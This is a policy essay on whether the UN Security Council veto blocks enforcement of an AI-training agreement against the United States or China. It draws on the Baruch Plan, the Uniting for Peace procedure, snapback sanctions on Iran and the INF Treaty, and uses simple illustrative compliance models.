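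A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, worked out the American position with its board of expert consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, led the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its most prominent member. They concluded that inspectors alone could not police national atomic programmes. Under their plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material, while governments and companies could do safer work under licence. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed, no state would gain a decisive lead by seizing the plants on its own soil.

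The plan included no penalties. Wu reports that James Conant, a member of Acheson's committee, told the consultants to leave sanctions to the Security Council. One consultant thought it would be presumptuous for technical experts to advise on sanctions. The group assumed that a serious violation would probably lead to war, and it wanted to make sure other countries would see the violation coming.

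*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published in March 1946, promised "a great measure of security against surprise attack". Its consultants estimated that a violator would need about a year to build enough atomic weapons to pose a serious threat. One of them illustrated this with an imaginary country called Ruritania, whose ruler sends soldiers to seize the international authority's plant. Even with good scientists, the ruler needs about a year to make a bomb. Other governments notice that their inspectors have disappeared, get no satisfactory answer and go to war with conventional weapons, bombing the plant first.

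President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he thought a warning was not enough. He estimated the warning time at three months to a year and expected new technology to shorten it.

The Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed adding sanctions when they met Baruch's team. According to Wu, they apparently thought that sanctions could not work in the political conditions of the time. Lilienthal granted that the plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson replied that absolute security was impossible. Baruch later asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for their views. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Spaatz supported them. In the end, Truman approved both the sanctions and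 removing the veto over them.

In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the speech presenting the proposal to the Commission on 14 June, Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the authority's work. He acknowledged that this challenged the veto, but said he wanted to remove it only for atomic energy. His main argument was that enforcement had to be fast. A state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, and long debates in the Council would use up that time.

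Both sides of the American argument assumed about a year's warning. The consultants thought this gave threatened countries enough time to defend themselves, while Baruch thought it was too short to let one permanent member hold up a response. Baruch knew that the ultimate penalty was war, but he did not explain who would punish the Soviet Union, the state that American officials considered most likely to cheat. Only the United States could have led such a war in 1946, and a Council vote would hardly have settled whether it did.

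A later American memorandum came close to conceding this. It pointed out that Article 51 of the Charter already lets a state under armed attack defend itself without first asking the Council, and suggested that the atomic treaty might define "armed attack" to include some preparations for one. If the parties had accepted that definition, they could have claimed a legal right to go to war over a violation even with the veto in place.

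### Gromyko's reply and the deadlock

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a different plan. States would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the parties would work out international supervision later. Gromyko rejected any change to the veto. In July he told a committee of the Commission that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members.

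His position served Soviet interests, but he also had a legal point. In December he objected that the proposals on the veto amounted to revising the Charter, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). The Americans replied that states would accept the exception to the veto freely and only for atomic energy. But even a freely accepted treaty could not have changed how the Council votes.

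On 30 December 1946, the Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, including the recommendation that no country should have a veto over punishment. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called this "a historic agreement" in the next day's New York Herald Tribune. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

This vote took place in the Atomic Energy Commission, where the Soviet Union could not block a report. In September 1947 the Soviet Union voted against the Commission's second report, and that passed too. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, place the first vote in the Security Council by mistake and say that people understood the abstentions as an effective veto.

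The Commission announced in its third report that it could make no further progress. The United States then asked the Security Council to approve the Commission's reports, and the Soviet Union vetoed the proposal in June 1948. Canada then proposed simply sending the reports to the General Assembly. The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) records that Gromyko considered this a matter of substance too, so he could have tried to block it with a double veto. He chose not to, and the Canadian proposal passed by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining.

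That autumn the Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with four abstentions, but had no power to impose it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the talks ended in November.

### Did the veto cause the failure?

The negotiations would almost certainly have failed even if Baruch had never mentioned the veto. The American and Soviet governments also disagreed about inspection and about when the United States would give up its bombs, and either dispute could have prevented an agreement.

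Baruch wanted the authority's staff to have free access to every country. Gromyko said this was incompatible with national sovereignty. The Soviet Union would accept periodic visits to declared plants, but it opposed permanent inspectors and offered almost nothing on searching for secret plants. It had some reason to fear inspection, because inspectors who could find a hidden bomb factory could also find military targets and see how weak the country was after the war. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence.

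The dispute over timing was just as difficult. The United States promised to stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones after a reliable control system was working, but never specified what would count as reliable. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The United States had also demobilised most of its army and was relying on the bomb to balance much larger Soviet forces.

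The stages of Baruch's plan made matters worse, because they left the United States with a practical veto while the Soviet Union was asked to give up its formal one. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". They explain that the authority would begin by surveying Soviet uranium and other resources, before the United States had given up anything comparable. The United States could then have abandoned the process and kept the information. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained at the time that the plan required the Soviet Union to show its only two good cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

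It is also doubtful that either leader wanted an agreement. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

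General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need another ten or twenty years to build its own bomb. Baruch believed that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it" (Williams 2005, *The Quick and the Dead*). According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales 2026), Oppenheimer later dismissed the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

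Still, the fight over the veto did some harm. Wu cites the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, who thought the fight let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Gromyko could defend the equality of the great powers, which Washington had itself supported in 1945, instead of explaining why Soviet plants should stay closed to outsiders.

In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that the control body might make some decisions by majority vote. The Americans did not pursue the offer, which would have moved the discussion from the Council's veto to the inspectors' powers, a less sensitive subject. Wu blames Baruch's inflexibility, although Baruch had resigned soon after the December 1946 vote.

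AI negotiators could make the same mistake by first demanding that Washington and Beijing give up their Security Council vetoes. They might then spend years arguing over a principle before learning whether either government would let inspectors into a data centre. The AI agency's own voting rules would be easier to negotiate, and would determine whether the agency could publish a finding against a great power.

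### The symptom argument

The Baruch Plan never came into force, so its history shows how hard it is to negotiate the veto away, but not how a Council without a veto would behave. Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless judge that the veto in Gromyko's plan was "probably strategically worthless", because the only real sanction after a breakdown would have been the threat of war.

Governments decide for themselves whether to fight. Without the veto, a majority in the Council could have voted to punish the Soviet Union, but the vote would not have made an unwilling American president start a war. A Soviet veto also would not have stopped a president who believed that an atomic attack was coming. With or without the veto, the outcome would have depended on military strength and on how much each side was prepared to risk.

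The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, offers a partial test. A state could not use its vote to block the League's findings on a dispute it was party to. Italy had a permanent seat on the League's Council when it invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, but it could not stop the other members from finding that it had gone to war in breach of the League's rules. They began economic sanctions in November. The sanctions restricted loans and arms sales to Italy and imports from it, but left out oil, which the Italian army needed, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. The British and French governments feared war with Italy and wanted its help against Germany. Italy conquered Ethiopia by May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

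Italy's case supports much of the symptom argument. No veto could block the League, and it acted quickly, but its leading members chose penalties too weak to stop the invasion. The United States and China are far stronger than Italy was in 1935, and other countries have even more to lose by confronting them.

But the case also shows that governments can penalise a great power without going to war with it. The sanctions on Russia since 2022 are a larger example, against a country with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe's judgement about 1946 is therefore hard to apply directly to AI. Baruch and his critics were thinking about a violator that might soon have atomic bombs, and they saw few options between protest and war. The countries that supply an AI developer's chips could stop selling them without using force, although the accused state could retaliate against their trade.

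### A simple model of compliance

A short formula helps to separate the effect of the veto from everything else that might restrain a government. Suppose that a state keeps to an agreement when the cost it expects from a violation is at least as large as the gain:

p(qC + R) ≥ G

Here p is the chance that someone detects the violation, and q is the chance that the Security Council then acts. C is the harm the Council's action would do to the state. R is all other harm to the state after detection, such as penalties from individual governments, lost trade and the risk that rivals will stop keeping the agreement. G is what the state gains by violating the agreement.

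The values below are invented, and the units are meaningful only for comparing the cases. In every case, the chance of detection is 0.8, other costs are 5, and the gain is 10.

| State | Chance the Council acts (q) | Cost it imposes (C) | Expected cost | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state with no protector | 0.6 | 20 | 13.6 | Yes |
| A permanent member with a veto | 0 | Irrelevant | 4 | No |
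| The same permanent member after the veto is gone | 0.2 | 8 | 5.28 | No |

The state with no protector expects to lose 0.8 × (0.6 × 20 + 5), or 13.6. A permanent member can reduce the Council's part to zero, so it expects to lose only 0.8 × 5, or 4. Other costs would have to rise from 5 to at least 12.5 for it to comply.

Abolishing the veto raises the expected cost only to 5.28. Most Council members would still be afraid to act against a great power, so q is low. They would also choose milder penalties, which a large economy could more easily absorb, so C is low too. Other costs would still have to reach 10.9. On these numbers, removing the veto provides about an eighth of what is needed to make a permanent member comply.

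The result depends heavily on the guesses about q and C. If the Council would impose the full penalty of 20, it would need to act only about 38% of the time for the permanent member to comply, but if it would impose at most 8, it would need to act about 94% of the time. Abolishing the veto would therefore solve the problem only if the Council would often impose harsh penalties on the United States or China. The League's treatment of Italy suggests that it would not, though this is only one case.

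Better inspection would not deter the permanent member either. Even if detection were certain, that member would expect to lose 5 with a veto and 6.6 without one, well below its gain of 10 from cheating. Detection matters more for the state with no protector, which would start to cheat if its chance of being caught fell below about 59%.

The gain from cheating, G, may be the hardest to estimate. If it were 15 instead of 10, even the unprotected state would break the agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add little to a country's security once it can survive an attack and strike back, whereas AI has no obvious point at which greater ability stops being useful. A government that believed this might think the gain from a forbidden training run far outweighed any penalty the Council could impose. But if a government mainly feared losing control of its own AI, it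 might see hardly any gain in breaking the limit and would comply with or without a veto.

The model does not account for governments' uncertainty about these probabilities, or for leaders who sometimes take risks that a calculation would rule out. The formula also treats its terms as independent, although the Council is more likely to agree on a mild penalty than a harsh one. More importantly, the table omits how a Council decision could change the chance of detection and the penalties that governments impose on their own, so it may understate what the veto prevents.

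### What the veto blocks short of war

Removing the veto could help with investigations, for example. An AI agency's own inspectors would be of little use if the accused government closed its data centres to them, but without a veto the Council could use Chapter VII to require other UN members to help. It could order South Korea and the Netherlands to hand over sales records for memory chips and chipmaking machines, or order the home governments of cloud companies to collect information about the companies' customers. None of this would need the consent of the United States or China, although a company based in either country could still hide what it did there.

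The Council's endorsement of a finding would probably matter less. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed the Council's approval of the Atomic Energy Commission's reports, but the American delegate, Philip Jessup, noted that the reports were already public and that any UN member could ask the General Assembly to discuss them. That vote, however, was about a plan for a treaty, not about whether a state had cheated. Governments that could not judge technical evidence about a training run might find an endorsement more useful.

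Removing the veto could make the Council's findings less persuasive. When the Council condemns a state today, all five permanent members, who often disagree, have at least allowed it. If the United States pushed through a finding over China's objection, many governments would see it as a verdict by China's rivals. The Soviet Union had the same worry in 1946. Summerscales quotes the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis, who says Soviet leaders believed the Americans had an unfair advantage in the Council. Permanent members would still be unequal without the veto, because a state with many allies could protect itself by winning votes.

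Losing binding sanctions is more serious, because only the Council can oblige countries outside a coalition to join in. If it did, a neutral country that let companies route the banned trade through it would be in breach of the Charter. Governments can enforce such sanctions badly, as the sanctions on North Korea's foreign workers show, but some countries that would otherwise have stayed out would comply.

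The Council can also give legal cover to governments that already want to act. If the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines to China, a Council order to do so would prevail over any trade agreement that China accused the Dutch of breaking. It would also be harder for China to single out the Netherlands for retaliation, since the Dutch government could say it had no choice.

These effects could matter more together than the table suggests. Suppose that a Council without a veto still seldom imposed sanctions on a permanent member, but usually ordered an investigation and endorsed a sound report. Suppose too that the investigation raised the chance of detection to 0.9 and the endorsement persuaded other governments to double their own penalties from 5 to 10. The expected cost would then be 0.9 × (0.2 × 8 + 10), or 10.44, just enough to make the permanent member comply. A doubling is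 optimistic, but the veto could matter in this way even if the Council would hardly ever punish a great power.

The United States or China might also quit an AI agreement if the Council could order penalties against it. Japan announced its withdrawal from the League in March 1933, a month after the League's Assembly condemned its seizure of Manchuria, and Italy left in 1937. A country that quit an AI agreement would probably expel the inspectors too. If that halved the chance of detection to 0.4, the expected loss from a violation would fall to 2.64, which is less than the 4 that a permanent member faces with a veto. An unenforceable agreement that keeps inspectors in both countries may therefore restrain them more than an enforceable one that they abandon.

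A referral against the United States or China would fail, but the veto is only part of the reason. Without it, the Council's members would still seldom dare to act against either country. Removing the veto would have some value, however, because governments willing to withhold chips would have a safer legal position and more partners if the Council could back them.

Partial limits on the veto, or stronger penalties outside the Council, might bring some of these benefits with smaller concessions than abolition would require. Abolition would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, and neither is likely to make many concessions that large. If negotiators could get only one such concession, permanent inspectors at the largest data centres in both countries would probably be worth more than a Council whose members could vote for sanctions but were afraid to.

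## Can the veto be limited or bypassed within the United Nations?

UN members have tried several ways to limit the veto or work around it without amending the Charter. Most of these methods rely on persuasion. The exception is snapback, which could impose binding sanctions on the United States or China over that country's objection, but only if both had first let the Security Council set it up.

### Promises not to use the veto

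In 2001 a commission launched by Canada, partly in response to the massacres in Rwanda and Srebrenica, asked the permanent members not to veto military action to protect civilians unless their "vital state interests" were involved. At a UN summit in 2005, governments accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide and similar crimes but did not mention the veto. China, Russia and the United States had reportedly objected to mentioning it, according to Security Council Report.

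In 2015, France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily and collectively agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The same year, a group of smaller states wrote a voluntary code of conduct for every government that might sit on the Council. Governments that sign it promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The word "credible", which Britain made a condition of its support, leaves each government to judge which drafts the promise covers.

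By March 2026, 107 states supported the French-Mexican initiative and 130 supported the code. Of the permanent members, only Britain and France had accepted the code, and only France backed the initiative. Free Malaysia Today's *France says 11 more countries back limiting vetoes at UN Security Council* (2026) reported that eleven African states joined the initiative in May, bringing its total to 118. In September Britain backed the draft resolution that France and Mexico want the General Assembly to adopt, according to AFP's *安保理常任理事国の拒否権制限する決議案、英国も賛同* (2026). France is seeking 129 supporters, two thirds of the UN's members, for the resolution, which would not be binding.

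Britain and France gave up little by making these promises, because neither has cast a veto since 1989. The United States, China and Russia, which have cast every veto since then, have not made them. Neither text would cover a violation of an AI agreement unless somebody had already used the AI system to commit an atrocity.

An AI treaty could include a promise not to veto action on the agency's reports, but a veto that broke the promise would still count. The United States and China would probably ask for an exception for vital interests, like the one in the 2001 report, and either could plausibly call frontier AI a vital interest.

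### Reviving the duty to abstain

The Charter's existing rule that a party to a dispute must abstain has been gaining support. In the Pact for the Future, a 2024 UN declaration, world leaders called for states to follow the rule fully. At a Council debate in November 2025, nine governments from outside the Council, some speaking for larger groups, asked for the same thing, but no Council member did.

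Security Council Report discusses several ways to revive the rule. The Council could define a "dispute" and a "party" to one, although its permanent members have little reason to help. The General Assembly could adopt its own definitions, which would carry less legal weight, or ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Governments that draft a resolution could also state that it falls under Chapter VI, where the rule applies. They seldom do so, which lets an accused member argue that the rule does not cover the vote.

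An AI treaty could remove some of this uncertainty by providing that a state that contests the agency's finding is a party to a dispute. The United States would then find it harder to claim that no dispute existed. If it voted anyway, the Council's president could in theory refuse to count its vote, and overturning that ruling would take nine votes. No president seems to have tried this against a permanent member.

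The duty does not cover sanctions, so a fully revived rule would at most let the Council order an investigation or recommend that a training run stop. This would be useful if the accused state had shut out the agency's inspectors, but it would add little if the inspectors had already documented the violation.

### Taking a case to the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. In November 1950, after the Soviet Union had ended its boycott of the Security Council and could again block action on Korea, the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. It lets the Assembly take up a matter when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting, and recommend collective measures, including force. Any nine Council members can refer a matter to the Assembly, and the veto does not apply to that vote. A majority of the Assembly can also call an emergency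 session, within 24 hours if necessary. The Assembly's recommendations need the support of two thirds of those voting.

The Council has used the Uniting for Peace procedure eight times and the Assembly five. The closest precedent for a ban on selling AI chips is the Assembly's recommendation in May 1951 that states stop shipping arms, petroleum and other strategic goods to China and North Korea. In February, the Assembly had found that the People's Republic of China, which did not yet hold China's UN seat, had committed aggression in Korea. The May resolution mainly gave UN backing to the many Western governments already restricting that trade and encouraged others to follow. The war continued for another two years after it passed.

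Two crises in the autumn of 1956 show how much the Assembly's success after a veto depends on outside pressure. Britain and France, which were about to attack Egypt over the Suez Canal, vetoed Council action, and the Council sent the matter to the Assembly. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, and Britain and France had withdrawn by the end of December. Within days of the Suez vetoes, the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Hungary. The Assembly demanded that Soviet troops leave, but they stayed.

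Henry Huiyao Wang, who heads a Chinese think tank, credits the Assembly with bringing peace to Suez by bypassing a deadlocked Council (Wang (2025), in *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges*). The contrast with Hungary suggests that the Assembly's role was more limited. The United States had refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to withdraw, but no country had comparable leverage over Moscow. An Assembly resolution against the United States or China would work only if another country or coalition could put similar pressure on it.

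The accused state might also win the vote. The Assembly has condemned American conduct by large majorities, as it did over Nicaragua, but China has many supporters among developing countries. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council, a smaller body without a veto, voted 19 to 17 against debating a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang. If China exceeded a limit on AI training, it might be able to keep the Assembly from reaching a two-thirds majority.

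The Assembly can also set up bodies to gather evidence without needing the emergency procedure. In December 2016, after Russia had repeatedly vetoed resolutions on Syria, the Assembly created an organisation to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes there for use in later trials. A similar body could track an AI programme after the accused state had expelled the agency's inspectors. It could use satellite images, shipping records and statements from former employees, but it could not order anyone to hand over documents.

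Wang proposes giving the General Assembly a share in binding decisions. Two thirds of its members, together with 15 members of a Security Council enlarged to 21, could override a single permanent member's veto, but two permanent members voting together could still block a decision. The United States would therefore be more likely than China to be overridden. China cast all fifteen of its vetoes between 2007 and 2025 jointly with Russia, according to Security Council Report, whereas the United States cast its recent vetoes on Gaza alone. The proposal would require a Charter amendment, which the United States could stop by declining to ratify it.

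### A debate after every veto

Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already discussing the same situation in an emergency session. Liechtenstein led the campaign for this rule, which the Assembly adopted by consensus. The United States, Britain and France were among its 83 sponsors. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier, and Security Council Report suggests that sponsoring the rule was an indirect way to draw attention to Russia's vetoes.

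When a veto leads to a General Assembly debate, the state that cast it may speak first but has no duty to explain itself. The Assembly had held thirteen of these debates by the end of 2025, and every permanent member whose veto led to one had chosen to speak. The debates have not visibly discouraged vetoes, which were unusually frequent in 2024.

The Assembly's debate on 1 October 2026 about the veto of the Iran sanctions panel was typical. China's representative said his country had voted to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong" and blamed the United States for abandoning the 2015 nuclear deal and attacking Iran during negotiations. A European Union delegate argued that the panel was still needed. Global Issues reported that the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, told members the debates could not "substitute for effective Security Council action". He was then due to send the Council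 a summary.

If the United States vetoed a resolution on one of its AI companies, it would face a debate like this within two weeks. The agency's evidence would reach a wider audience, and governments could begin to organise a response. But the rule applies only after a veto. An accused state would avoid both the resolution and the debate if it persuaded seven Council members not to support the draft, as happened with Russia's complaint about biological weapons. It would also avoid both if its opponents expected a veto and never put a draft to the vote.

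### How snapback reverses the vote

When the Council endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in July 2015, the Western powers were willing to lift the UN sanctions on Iran but feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them if Iran cheated. The same problem would also arise with AI. Resolution 2231 solved it for Iran by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so that a veto would restore them.

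According to UN News (2025), any participant in the deal (Iran, the European Union, Germany or any of the five permanent members) could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If that resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically.

Unlike a vote against ordinary sanctions, a vote against this draft helped to bring the sanctions back. To prevent this, Iran's supporters needed nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France. The United Nations recorded at the time that the arrangement would expire after ten years, when the Council would also drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda.

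The first attempt to use snapback failed. In August 2020, the United States notified the Council that Iran was in breach. Although it had left the deal two years earlier, the United States argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action. The next month, the United States declared that the sanctions were back in force, but hardly any other government treated them that way.

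### The return of sanctions on Iran

Britain, France and Germany, which were still participants, notified the Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was in breach, less than two months before the arrangement expired. They called Iran's violations "clear and deliberate" in a joint statement from the German Federal Foreign Office. They said that Iran had no civilian justification for its highly enriched uranium and that the IAEA could no longer account for it.

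The three governments offered to delay the sanctions if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed a new inspection agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September, but the Europeans did not think this was enough. The Russian Foreign Ministry had already condemned their notification in its *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France's unlawful actions* (2025). Russia and China had also proposed extending the deal by six months, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025).

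The Council voted on 19 September on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. With only four votes in favour, the draft would have failed even if nobody had held a veto. The vote was therefore an easier test of snapback than one in which most of the Council wanted to keep the sanctions lifted and a single permanent member brought them back.

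A week later the Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. The two countries needed nine votes for any delay, so they could not use their vetoes to get one. Russia's representative then said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Britain's representative said that every UN member would have to comply, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

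The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September, thirty days after the notification. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. The European Union restored its own measures two days later. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reported that Iran moved to suspend its new agreement with the IAEA, so inspectors lost some of the access that the sanctions were meant to secure.

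Russia and China have never accepted the result. Part of their legal argument is that the three European governments had themselves violated the deal and resolution 2231, and so could not invoke them. They also hold that the resolution expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, which would have ended the Council's work on the subject. The Council overruled their objections to discussing Iran by 11 votes to 2, with two abstentions, in March 2026 (The Express Tribune, 2026), and again by the same margin in June.

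Russia and China had more success in obstructing the bodies that were supposed to supervise the sanctions. At the June meeting, the United States accused them of blocking the sanctions committee's regular report. Liberia proposed that UN staff report on the sanctions until the committee could work again, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The Council's members did not approve the Secretary-General's nominees for the panel of experts, so the panel had never started work when Russia and China vetoed its renewal in September 2026. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) raised the possibility that France, Germany, Britain and the United States might set up a monitoring team outside the UN, as governments had done for North Korea.

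It is hard to tell whether the restored sanctions have changed Iran's behaviour, because American sanctions were already much broader and Iran has been at war with the United States and Israel since February 2026. Inspectors have also been unable to check Iran's stock of enriched uranium since the attacks of June 2025. But snapback did bypass the veto as its drafters intended. It took thirty days, compared with the more than ten months the Council needed in 2006.

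### Could an AI agreement copy snapback?

The Security Council could, in principle, bypass the veto by adopting a resolution under Chapter VII before an AI agreement took effect. The resolution would set out penalties for a serious violation, such as a worldwide ban on selling advanced chips to the violator, and immediately suspend them. If the agency later found that a state had exceeded the limit, the penalties would take effect after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. An accused United States would then need nine votes and no veto from China, Russia, Britain or France. It could not repeal the resolution by itself, since any other permanent member could veto the repeal.

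The drafters would have to depart from the Iranian model in several places. In 2025 Britain's representative argued that snapback required only a notification by one participant. If an AI resolution worked the same way, either China or the United States could accuse the other on weak evidence and then veto the resolution that would keep the penalties suspended. A finding by the agency's board, perhaps by a large majority, would be a safer trigger, though both countries would then care a great deal about who sat on the board.

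If the United States stopped the forbidden training run, China might still veto an end to the penalties in order to hold back a competitor. An expiry date would make matters worse, because the United States could veto renewal and wait for the penalties to lapse. It would be better for the penalties to end automatically once the agency certified that the violation had stopped.

The agency should also do the monitoring. Sanctions committees include all fifteen Council members and decide by consensus, so an accused permanent member would help supervise the sanctions against itself and could block the committee's work.

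Even a well-drafted resolution could pass only if the United States and China voted for it or abstained. Russia and China accepted resolution 2231 when the only state it could punish was Iran, which had no vote in the Council. A similar resolution on AI would have to specify penalties against the United States and China, either of which could veto it. The Council would also have to decide in advance that exceeding a limit on AI training threatened the peace. On Iran, the Council could build on nearly a decade of its own sanctions resolutions. Each government might still accept the risk of penalties to bind the other, but it would have to decide before knowing which of them would be accused first.

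States might not apply the penalties even after they came into force. Russia and China, which are among Iran's most important partners, refuse to recognise the sanctions on it, and this leaves Iran a way around them. If the United States or China were accused, it could also pressure suppliers directly. The main supplier states, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, all have close ties to Washington and would be very reluctant to cut off American companies, whatever the Council decided.

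They might be more willing to enforce penalties against China, but American export controls already keep much of the best equipment from reaching China, so a UN ban would add less. A snapback based on chips would therefore be hard to enforce against the United States and have less effect on China. The drafters might need different penalties for each country.

The earlier model of compliance used invented numbers: a permanent member faced a 0.8 chance of detection, other costs of 5 and a gain of 10 from cheating. Suppose that snapback gave the Council's full penalty of 20 a 0.9 chance of taking effect. If every state applied the penalty, the expected cost of cheating would be 0.8 × (0.9 × 20 + 5), or 18.4, well above the gain of 10. The member would still comply if states delivered at least about 42% of the intended harm. Below that, it would cheat even if the sanctions were legally in force.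 Partial enforcement could therefore be enough, but it would have to include the countries whose exports the violator could not replace.

### The devices compared

In the table, "great-power consent" means the consent of the United States and China, since either could be the accused state.

| Device | Legal force | Great-power consent | Effect on an accused permanent member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to veto | Political only, unless an AI treaty includes it; a veto still counts either way | Needed from the accused, which has to make the promise and keep it | None under the existing promises, which cover only atrocities |
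| Duty to abstain | Binding, but not for sanctions | Not needed in law; in practice the accused decides whether to obey | Could allow an investigation or a recommendation |
| Uniting for Peace | Recommendations only | Not needed | Condemnation, and political backing for states that want to impose penalties |
| Debate after a veto | The debate is automatic but decides nothing | Not needed | A public debate within ten working days |
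| Override of a single veto | Binding | Needed to amend the Charter | Sanctions possible, unless another permanent member joins the veto |
| Snapback | Binding on all UN members | Needed once, when the Council adopts the resolution | Sanctions return despite its objection, but only willing states apply them |

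## What would an agreement need in order to hold the two leading developers?

Even snapback would need the United States and China to consent in advance, so an agreement could instead leave the Security Council out of enforcement. To hold both countries to its terms, it would then have to work at each point where referral to the Council fails.

1. Evidence the accused state cannot withhold. A permanent member can veto a Council investigation and close its own data centres to inspectors.
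2. A finding on which the accused state has no vote. In the Council, states judge their own cases, and hardly any have observed the duty to abstain.
3. Consequences that need no fresh collective decision. The Council has to vote on every new sanction, and by then an accuser may have lost interest, as the United States did over Ukraine.
4. Costs large enough to matter to a great power. The penalties that agencies can impose themselves mostly take back benefits that neither country needs.
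5. A response that stops short of war. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so few governments would believe a threat to attack either of them over a training run.

These requirements partly conflict. A penalty that hurts the United States or China gives it a reason to retaliate, and an automatic penalty does more damage if the finding of a violation was wrong. No treaty in force meets all five requirements, but several meet some of them.

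### Reciprocity between rivals

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had no international agency to judge violations. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each could stop complying if the other cheated. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019) reports that the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and accepted extensive on-site inspections for the first time.

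Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and ten a year for another five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This allowed each side up to 185 inspections over thirteen years, all at sites named in the treaty, and the inspections ended in 2001. The two sides could discuss complaints in the treaty's Special Verification Commission, but it had no power to settle them.

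In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. A timeline by NTI (2019), a Washington group that works on nuclear risks, records that Russia denied it and replied the same month that American missile launchers broke the treaty. Inspections had ended thirteen years earlier, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence, much of which it would not publish. Russia began deploying the missile in 2017, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis*. The United States announced in October 2018 that it would leave the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) reports that both countries suspended the treaty on 2 February 2019 and that it lapsed six months later.

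Neither side needed permission to respond, and the response was peaceful. But it came more than four years after the accusation, and other governments had no neutral finding to help them choose between the two accounts. The penalty was also weak, because the end of the treaty freed Russia to openly deploy the missile it was accused of building in violation of the treaty. Reciprocity deters a government only while it values the other side's restraint more than its own freedom to build.

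It might work faster for AI. A country that has stopped building a type of missile needs years to start again, whereas an American developer could resume a suspended training run within days. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on chips with built-in controls, model the choice between restraint and cheating. They set the value of continued restraint by both sides at 1, and the value of losing an AI race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Restraint then holds if:

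V(1 − d)w < 1

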